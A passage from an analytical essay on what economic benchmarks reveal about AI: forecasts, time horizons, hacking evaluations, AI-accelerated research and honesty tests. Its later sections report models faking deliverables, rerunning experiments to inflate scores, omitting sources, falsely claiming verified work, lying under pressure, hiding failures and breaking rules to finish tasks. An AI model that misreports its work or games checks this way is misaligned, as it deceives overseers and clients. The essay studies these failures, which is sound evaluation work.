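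Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome such bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies talk this way when they predict a century of progress in a few years. But one can doubt Kapoor and colleagues without being a determinist. Firms may have changed little because the models weren't yet good enough. On DAYJOB, which gives agents short requests and full folders, the best agent still passed only about a quarter of its attempts in September 2026. A firm may be sensible to wait for better agents, and may change quickly once it has them.

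OpenRouter's figures partly support this objection. Agents' share of the text that models processed there stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September 2025. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, it rose every month, reaching 77% a year later, while total volume grew more than twentyfold. Slow organisations can't have held those users back much. But the figures exaggerate the change in work done, because an average agent request uses about five times as much text as a request outside coding and agent tasks. Also, about two-thirds of the text in a 2026 sample came from coding and agent tasks, which people can often hand over without regulatory approval or retraining a department.

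AI's capability may limit how quickly it raises a programmer's output, while a hospital may be limited more by how quickly it can reorganise its work. New companies can build their procedures around AI from the start, so how fast they take business from older firms will matter as much as how fast the older firms reform. Task scores don't measure either of these rates.

### Forecasts of tasks, occupations and profits

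In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group forecast when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and reached 50% in 2116.

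An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they should also be able to do every occupation. The definitions don't justify a gap of 69 years between the two dates. Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents think of the meetings and responsibilities that a list of tasks leaves out, or perhaps neither group had thought the question through. The two dates were also 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. These forecasts show what researchers believed before any of the models on GDPval's leaderboard existed, and they are poor evidence about what will happen by 2047.

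Newer surveys mostly ask about the next few years. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years, with about two-thirds of the cut coming from reduced hiring. American executives predicted a 1.2% fall in employment at their own firms, while American employees predicted a 0.5% rise at theirs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that larger companies expected to cut staff and smaller ones expected to add a few. Technical workers surveyed by METR were much more optimistic. The median respondent put the value of AI-assisted work at twice the unassisted level in March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

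An advantage of these forecasts is that they can be checked soon. Long-range forecasts need a definition of success, and some still use the Turing test. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question on when general AI will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on sets of exam and programming questions. A system that did most of the world's office work could fail to meet these criteria because it could not physically assemble the car or did not pass as human, so forecasts on this question are a poor substitute for forecasts about jobs.

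### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure for projecting progress. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They recorded how long skilled people needed for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then how often each model succeeded. If t is a task's length in human working time, they fitted a curve of the form

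chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where k sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and k = 1. It succeeds on 67% of four-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and only 33% of 16-hour tasks. An employer who needs 80% reliability should therefore think of it as a two-hour model. The eight hours are the human's, and the model may finish in minutes.

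Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of roughly 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, they would have reached a little under seven hours by November 2026. By then the best models often completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the old trend, if anything, underestimated progress. That month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

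Measuring AI by time horizon works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This was true on GDPval, where Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily after that. But on the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly with task length, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon can't summarise AI performance on that kind of work.

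How long a task takes a person depends on its tedium as well as its difficulty. In the Center's examples, an illustrator may spend a day on a picture that an image generator produces in a minute, whereas transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a fast video game is quick for a professional and beyond many agents. A longer software task usually adds more decisions that depend on earlier ones, and a longer report probably does too, which may be why length predicts failure for those tasks. The flat line is somewhat uncertain because even Claude Fable 5 had only 38 successes across all task lengths. Numbers that small could hide a gentle decline, but probably not a steep one like METR's.

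A one-day time horizon on software tasks doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work in architecture or music. Applying the number to those fields assumes that whatever makes work slow for people also makes it hard for machines.

### Extending the curves

Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the scores of OpenAI's models on GDPval had risen roughly in a straight line. The win-or-tie rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 39% for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 1.8 percentage points a month. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would have scored 53% in April 2026, but it scored 84.9%. A new line through the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 scores would reach 100%, the highest possible score, by July 2026 and then exceed it.

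Once a model always beats the human deliverables, the test can't measure further improvement unless those deliverables change. Fitting a different curve can keep the projected score below 100%, but it doesn't remove this limit. The 220 graded tasks have also been public since 2025, so a projection has to assume either that developers did not train their models on them or that training on them helps equally with other work.

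Extrapolating scores on the Remote Labor Index is riskier still, because two reasonable curves give very different forecasts within months. If the best score keeps doubling every three months from November's 41.3%, it will reach 83% in February 2027. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose from about 0.026 to 0.70 in the 13 months after the index's launch. If they keep growing by the same average percentage each month, they will reach 1.5 in February, which is a score of 60%.

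Both projections assume that agents will learn to complete the remaining projects as they did the earlier ones, though the remaining projects may need skills that no agent yet has. They also assume that testers will keep adding time, software and money, as they did between the first results and the July results. Estimating lost income from either figure would require more data, such as how many more animations clients would commission if each cost a tenth as much.

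## What economic scores say about dangerous abilities

A model that gets better at paid work has usually become more capable in general, which may also make it better at harmful work. A rising economic score is therefore a reason to test a model for dangerous abilities. These tests are still worth running when the score stays flat. In 2026, for example, one OpenAI model scored almost the same as its predecessor on a widely used general index but was far better at breaking into computer networks.

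### Why useful and dangerous abilities tend to rise together

An agent that finishes a freelance project has to plan the work, operate unfamiliar software, notice when something has failed and try another way. The same skills would help it break into a company's network. According to gentic.news, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has warned that hacking ability is emerging from general improvements in AI.

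Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely benchmark scores move together. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and put them on a common scale. They then looked for a single weighted total,

general score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is a model's score on one test and the weights w make the total vary as much as possible between models. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in all 12 scores. With so few models, chance alone would give about a fifth if the tests had nothing in common.

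Ren and colleagues checked whether tests that researchers had used to measure alignment, meaning how well AI follows people's goals, tracked this general score. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, where AI models grade conversations. A company could therefore raise such scores just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". GDPval's graders also choose the better of two pieces of work, so a higher win rate is probably no better evidence of safety than a higher Chatbot Arena score.

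These results make it likely that economic scores partly reflect general ability. They are weaker evidence about danger, because none of the 12 tests involved attacking a computer or doing a paid job. The tests were also only loosely related, with an average correlation of 0.675, so a typical test explained about 46% (0.675²) of the variation in another.

The link may be weaker still among today's best models. Ren and colleagues included very weak models as well as strong ones, and a wide range tends to raise correlations. For example, height predicts vocabulary quite well among children aged 4 to 16, because older children are taller and know more words, but it predicts almost nothing about vocabulary among adults. Similarly, an economic score may indicate that a 2026 model is both more useful and more dangerous than a 2023 one, but be a poor guide to which of two 2026 models is more dangerous.

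### Breaking into a company's network

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. It solved 71.4% of the expert-level hacking challenges in AISI's spring 2026 tests, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), but completed 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because one set of tasks may be harder than the other.

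Comparing two models on the same tests avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% on GDPval, less than five points behind GPT-5.5. On the expert hacking challenges, it scored 48.6%, almost 23 points behind, according to gentic.news. Anyone judging the two models by their office work would have thought them much more alike than they were.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can watch an attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 was the second model to do it, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

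The institute then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended defensive practices, and AISI had not planted a way in. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model fees, less than the $200 that clients paid for the median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index.

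AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could make them do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions made the task easier, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, they don't explain the difference between the models.

The table shows this jump alongside other scores for the same two models. Most figures come from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The FrontierCyber results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI.

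| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index of general ability | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional projects) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench (practical work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Exploiting software flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber (attacks on real systems) | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy | No successes | Success in all 11 completed runs |

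The general index gave no warning. The AutomationBench score more than doubled, which would have given a tester good reason to check hacking next. The score on Agents' Last Exam, which also measures professional work, rose by less than six points. This comparison shows that the choice of test matters, but we can't tell from one pair of models which economic test usually gives the best warning.

A large jump in hacking ability helps defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during testing, which the company is reporting to the software's maintainers. How much the risk rises depends on who gets the ability first and how quickly defenders use it.

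### Dangerous skills with little weight in the economy

Even if an economic test included a dangerous skill, a large improvement in that skill could easily go unnoticed in the overall score. Suppose computer security were one of GDPval's 44 occupations. It would supply five of the 220 public tasks, so a model that went from losing all five comparisons to winning them all would gain only 2.3 percentage points, which is about as much as chance can shift a GDPval score.

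Weighting by wages can make the problem far worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, covers AI that could replace the experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and suggests there may be only hundreds of these experts in the world. If 500 of them earned $300,000 a year each, their total pay would be $150 million, or 0.005% of the $3 trillion earned in GDPval's occupations. An AI could go from doing none of their work to doing all of it with no visible change in its pay-weighted score.

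Wages reflect what employers will pay for a skill, which has little to do with how much harm someone could do with it. Economic tests also leave out work that nobody can legally sell. Testing for a particular dangerous ability is the only reliable way to find out whether a model has it.

### When the paid work is AI research

AI research is different because doing it well can itself create danger. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, all kinds of dangerous abilities may arrive before developers have safeguards for them. A measure of paid work that includes AI research can therefore measure this risk directly.

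OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents were much better at some kinds of research than at others. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

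The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it depends on their choices as well as on the agents' ability. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks made up 5% of those handed over in March and 43% in October, the success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The rate is at least as likely to understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI also tracks code changes and experiments, which helps, but neither measures how much useful research gets done.

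METR looked at the results of the research instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, by this measure, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

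Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

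If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that a model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it as well as on better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model,

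progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays fixed, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this factor to about ten, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. She notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve.

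The agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The programmers in METR's first trial also thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed fixed. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. The model he uses makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Tripling progress would take 7.4 times as much labour if computing power stayed fixed, but only three times as much if computing power also tripled. Tadepalli concludes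 that AI itself explains less than half of the acceleration.

METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the computing power used for experiments. The disagreement matters to a government that wants to slow AI development, because limits on research computing would work better if Tadepalli is right. It matters less for estimating how soon dangerous abilities might appear, which depends on the total pace of progress, whatever its cause.

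### How developers set their thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks name thresholds at which a company should take stronger precautions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The table gives examples of these thresholds from Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

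| Company | Risk | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | AI gives significant help to people with basic technical training | A dangerous ability |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI | People rely heavily on AI that has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge | Reliance, access and ability |
| Anthropic | Automated research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Economic work, or its results |
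| OpenAI | Cyberattacks ("Critical") | AI can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, without human help | A dangerous ability |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement ("High") | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Economic work |

None of these thresholds uses a general economic score such as GDPval's. When the danger comes from a particular skill, the companies describe that skill. OpenAI was still using this definition of "Critical" in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold. It later confirmed that the model had, and AISI's results on Zero Energy support that rating.

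Both companies judge research automation by economic work. Anthropic's first condition is close to Nilsson's employment test, applied to one employer's research staff. Anthropic counts a cost within a factor of five as competitive, so AI could meet the condition even if it cost somewhat more than the people it replaced.

A threshold that requires AI to replace everyone could be reached too late, since AI might greatly speed up research while people still did part of the job. METR thought Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had overlooked this possibility. The doubling condition covers this case. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' normal progress in one. If abilities normally grew as much in a year as a ninefold increase in computing power would allow, the threshold would be a year's growth equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

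It is hard to tell when AI has met this condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

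### Job loss and dependence on AI

Economic measures are the right tool for some risks. The Center for AI Safety publishes the Remote Labor Index so that governments and the public can see automation coming, and the index suits that purpose because its projects resemble ordinary work. A labour ministry would learn very little from a hacking test about which workers will need retraining.

OpenAI's framework seems to leave out harms such as job losses. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Job losses could reach that size, since a tenth of the pay in GDPval's occupations is about $300 billion a year. But OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if people would feel the harm immediately or could not remedy it. Unemployment usually builds over months or years, and governments can respond with benefits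 or retraining. These criteria are a reasonable way to decide which risks should delay a model's release, but someone else has to monitor the labour market.

Dependence on AI is both an economic risk and a safety risk. As models do better work, organisations will give them more of it, so a failure or an act of sabotage could do more damage even if the models had gained no new abilities. Anthropic expects this problem to appear first inside AI companies, where models could influence how developers train later models and the evidence developers use to judge whether those models are safe.

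An economic score can indicate when people will want to rely on a model, but it doesn't measure how much they already do. If one hospital uses a model to draft letters and another lets it change prescriptions, the model has the same score in both, though a mistake in the second could kill a patient. To assess that risk, an inspector would need to know what the model can change and who checks its work.

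## Honesty about the work

People who check an AI's work usually start from the AI's account of what it did. That account is useful only if it is honest, meaning that the AI says what it believes. Honesty is different from accuracy, which means that what the AI believes is correct. A mechanic who sincerely tells a customer that her nearly worn-out brakes will last another year is honest, even though he is wrong. He would be dishonest if he knew her brakes were fine and told her to buy new ones.

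An employer could send the first mechanic on a training course, but the second already knows enough, and more training might only make his dishonesty more convincing. Economic tests reward an AI for the kind of knowledge such a course teaches, but they penalise dishonesty only when a grader notices it.

### Asking the same question with and without pressure

Several of the researchers who had warned of safetywashing later built a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as saying something that differs from what one believes, intending someone else to believe it. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. For this test, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to say anything else.

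The benchmark has 1,500 cases, most of them about a fact that anyone can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers give the model a message that pressures it to say something false. They also ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. An AI judge then works out which answer each reply commits the model to, and a program compares the reply under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the reply counts as a lie. If the model dodges the question under pressure, or its neutral answers conflict, the case doesn't count as a lie.

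Some cases pressure the model to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics or continue a text that already contains false claims. In the form closest to ordinary work, the model's instructions contain a fact the user can't see and encourage the model to tell the user something else. For instance, a shop might tell its chatbot that a heater failed a safety test and ask it to keep customers confident. The neutral questions are unnecessary here because the model has just read the fact.

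Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true, its replies matched their automatic verdict 83.6% of the time. This suggests that most of the supposed lies weren't just mistakes. The automatic verdicts are imperfect, however, and matched the researchers' own labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases.

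Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more computing power tended to know more but also to lie more.

Part of the second result may come from the scoring. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, and a model can lie only when it has a belief to contradict. Suppose a small model has a clear belief in 60% of cases and a large one in 90%, and each lies in half of those. The small model gets an honesty score of 70% and the large one 55%, although they are equally ready to lie. Even allowing for this, the results don't suggest that making a model larger makes it more honest. A model that scores higher on GDPval because it knows more could be just as ready to lie as one that scores lower.

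Scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which measure the share of cases in which a model did not lie, ranged from about 42% to 96% in October 2026.

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning before it answers | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning before it answers | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning before it answers | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 56.9% |
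| o3-mini, high effort | 46.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6% |

High scores are evidently possible, and they depend on more than general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 but lied more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher when it reasoned before answering. When Ren and colleagues told one small, older model to be honest and truthful, its score rose by about 12 points, though it still lied often.

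A score of 95% includes evasive or unclear cases, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25% to 35% across models. If that holds for Sonnet 4, it gave a straight, honest answer in about 60% to 70% of cases. In some cases, including about half of those on disinformation, the message explicitly asks for the false statement. A user who asks for a false article isn't deceived by getting one, though its readers may be, so the benchmark partly measures how readily a model follows instructions.

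MASK also counts only false statements, so a model that leaves out inconvenient facts can get a perfect score. A model reporting on its work has many chances to leave out such facts.

### When the grader sees only the result

Graders usually see what an agent delivered, not how it made it. In the Remote Labor Index, an agent that can't build a client's 3D model fails the project if it admits this or if a judge catches it faking the model, but it passes if the fake fools the judges. Faking may therefore raise the agent's score and can't lower it.

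One client in the index supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room to scale and render the pictures from it, so that they show a room the client could build. GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, and its attractive picture of the bathroom came from an image generator instead of that model.

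A judge has to inspect the 3D file itself to catch this, and the Center for AI Safety's automated judge did that poorly. A client who trusted the picture might order a bath that doesn't fit. Labelling the picture an artist's impression would have been honest of GPT-5.5, though the picture still wouldn't have been what the client asked for.

An experiment by Epoch AI gives a fuller view because the researchers could read the models' reasoning as well as their final reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better way of refining a trained model. The researchers compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

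The models' own reports made the work sound much better. When they stopped making progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a lucky score would look like improvement. If chance varies scores with a standard deviation of one point, a single run of a worthless method gains nothing on average, but the best of ten runs gains about 1.5 points. Both models recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of a model in training. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the results, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also described their methods at length, though the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on.

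Owen and Bye say that the reports weren't directly untrue, so MASK's way of counting lies would probably have missed the problem. They are also unsure how much of the problem was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check all of the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of handing it over. The experiment covered a single research task, and human researchers also report their luckiest runs, so it can't show that AI is less honest than they are.

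A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score on the same task, probably because its training data included the human method. It based its method on a partial copy of the human one and searched the code it had been given for the human method's name, but never mentioned that method in its report. A grader who saw only the score and the report might have credited the model with inventing its method.

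*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested a similar point on AI-generated research papers. It concludes that an automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviewers who could also examine the material behind each paper found three kinds of failure.

### Claims to have finished

The plainest form of dishonesty about work is claiming to have done something one hasn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes a case from the company's own research. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a draft to present an equation as computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When someone challenged it, the model found that its script had inserted the known answer. The number in the draft may well have been right, in which case a grader with an answer key would have found nothing wrong.

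To estimate how common such claims are, OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write the last reply and uses automatic labelling to find misconduct. In these simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI checked its simulations against real use, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5. A 30% fall is a factor of about 1.4, so the improvement is no larger than the usual error, although comparing one simulation with another should cancel some of that error.

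OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports larger differences on two direct tests. The first used coding tasks that OpenAI had picked because they tend to elicit misleading responses from models. GPT-5.6 Sol's final messages were four times as likely as GPT-6 Astra's to misrepresent what the model had done, checked or had access to. In the second, the model needed to search for information but its search tool didn't work, and Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra did.

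These ratios suggest real progress, but they are little help in estimating how often a customer will encounter a false claim, because a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold. OpenAI also ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses to discourage this kind of deception.

A replay of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI gives a better idea of how common dishonest reports are. An AI monitor flagged minor misconduct in 13.6% of Astra's attempts and 19.5% of Sol's. Minor misconduct typically means overstating confidence or success, but it includes other things, so the rate of dishonest reports must be lower. The monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there, so some of the apparent improvement could be misconduct that is harder to detect. This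 affects the two direct tests less because they score the final message.

The improvement may not have lasted. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, an explainer on the technology site Pickuma, Owen (2026) relays a report by The New Stack that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. He warns that the headline gives no baseline for the comparison.

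### A requirement in Turing's game, a shortcut at work

Turing's game requires a machine to deceive, but paid work rarely does. An agent could complete every project in the Remote Labor Index and tell each client exactly how it did the work. The economic tests are clearly better in this respect, because an honest system can get a perfect score.

Deception is only a shortcut in these tests, attractive when the real work is hard and the checking is light. Closer checking therefore changes more than it does in Turing's game, where a sharper interrogator makes the machine's task harder but the task is still to disguise itself. If a judge opens the 3D file, the fake picture is useless and the agent has to build a proper model to pass. But slightly closer checking might just produce better fakes.

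Testers could also make a caught fake cost more than an admitted failure. Suppose an agent gets one point for an accepted project, none for admitting that it failed, and loses P points if a judge catches it faking. If judges catch a share d of fakes, the average score for faking is

(1 − d) − d × P,

which is below zero only if P is greater than (1 − d)/d. If judges catch half of all fakes, any penalty above one point is enough. If they catch one in five, the penalty has to be more than four points.

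### Whether customers would punish it

Employers already impose penalties like this. A freelancer who fakes a render may lose the fee, the client and the good rating that would have attracted the next client. Those losses can easily exceed four times what the fake would have earned. Defenders of economic tests can therefore reply that dishonest AI will lose customers to honest AI, whatever the benchmarks reward.

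Recent events give this reply some support. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most users' feedback was negative. He says the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

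OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back from the public, which is evidence of what a developer will do when its own tests go badly. Users disliked GPT-6.2 Astra for faults they ran into every day. Customers did not catch a well-hidden lie in either case, and a client who never opens the 3D file would not know there was anything to complain about.

Many clients would be sensible not to check a deliverable for false claims, because checking is expensive. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a GDPval deliverable, which costs $109 at $60 an hour. If 2% of deliverables contain a false claim, and a review always finds it, reviewing everything for this reason alone is worthwhile only if a typical false claim would do more than $5,450 of damage. Few slide decks could do that much. If models become more honest and the rate falls to 0.5%, the damage would have to exceed $21,800. But if clients respond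 by checking less often, the remaining lies are less likely to be caught.

Spot checks are cheaper, but they need heavier penalties. By the formula above, a client who checks one deliverable in 20 has to make the penalty for a caught fake more than 19 times the gain from an undetected one. The prospect of losing a career may be enough to deter a freelancer, but a customer's anger can change a model's behavior only if the developer hears about the lie and trains the next version differently.

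Markets are also slow to reflect harm that is rare but very large. Suppose a model saves its users $50 a task, but once in 100,000 tasks it falsely reports that it has tested something, and the resulting accident costs $10 million. The average loss from these accidents is $100 a task, so the model does more harm than good. Yet a company that gives it 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of never seeing such an accident, and would sincerely recommend the model to others. The people who are hurt may not be customers.

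The reply also assumes that the employer is the one being lied to. But lying on an employer's behalf can make the employer money, as withholding refunds did in the simulated vending businesses. The shop that wants its chatbot to keep quiet about the failed heater would see a low MASK score as an advantage. Its customers would prefer an honest chatbot, but they don't choose the model, and they may not learn about the heater until after they have bought it.

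## Keeping to rules and values under pressure

An agent can break a rule to finish a job and still report its work honestly. Most tests of economic work would not reveal this, so a system that breaks rules can get the same score as one that follows them. An agent can always try to fake a result, but the tasks rarely include a rule that makes the job harder to finish, such as requiring a signature or a customer's consent. GDPval's graders flagged a few catastrophic deliverables, but they judged only the finished work.

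### Two systems with the same score

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, each finish 90% of ordinary tasks, so they score the same on a set of 100. When a rule blocks the goal, A stops and says so, while B breaks the rule. If ten of the tasks are replaced with ones that nobody can finish without breaking a rule, B breaks the rule in all ten and finishes nine, while A finishes none.

| Tasks and scoring | A | B |
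|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary tasks, counting finished tasks | 90 | 90 |
| 90 ordinary and 10 blocked tasks, counting finished tasks | 81 | 90 |
| The same mixture, counting correct stops and excluding violations | 91 | 81 |

A test that tempts systems to break rules also needs different scoring, because the usual scoring favours a system that breaks them to finish the task. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) points out that when every route to the goal breaks a rule, a justified refusal is the right conduct. Testers also need to include ordinary tasks, since a system that refused everything would handle the blocked tasks perfectly. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) warns that if testers score trust and completion separately, an agent can improve one at the expense of the other.

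*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven benchmarks of professional work, including GDPval and APEX-Agents, and found a safety component in only one, Zapier's *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). Zapier makes software that links business applications. In the benchmark's tasks, an agent has to follow a policy document while moving data between systems such as an inbox, a calendar and a customer database. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places.

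That makes AutomationBench harder to pass by ignoring the rules, but its score mixes conduct with ability, because an agent may fail by disregarding the policy or by not finding the right record. The program also checks only the final data, so it could miss that an agent read a confidential file along the way.

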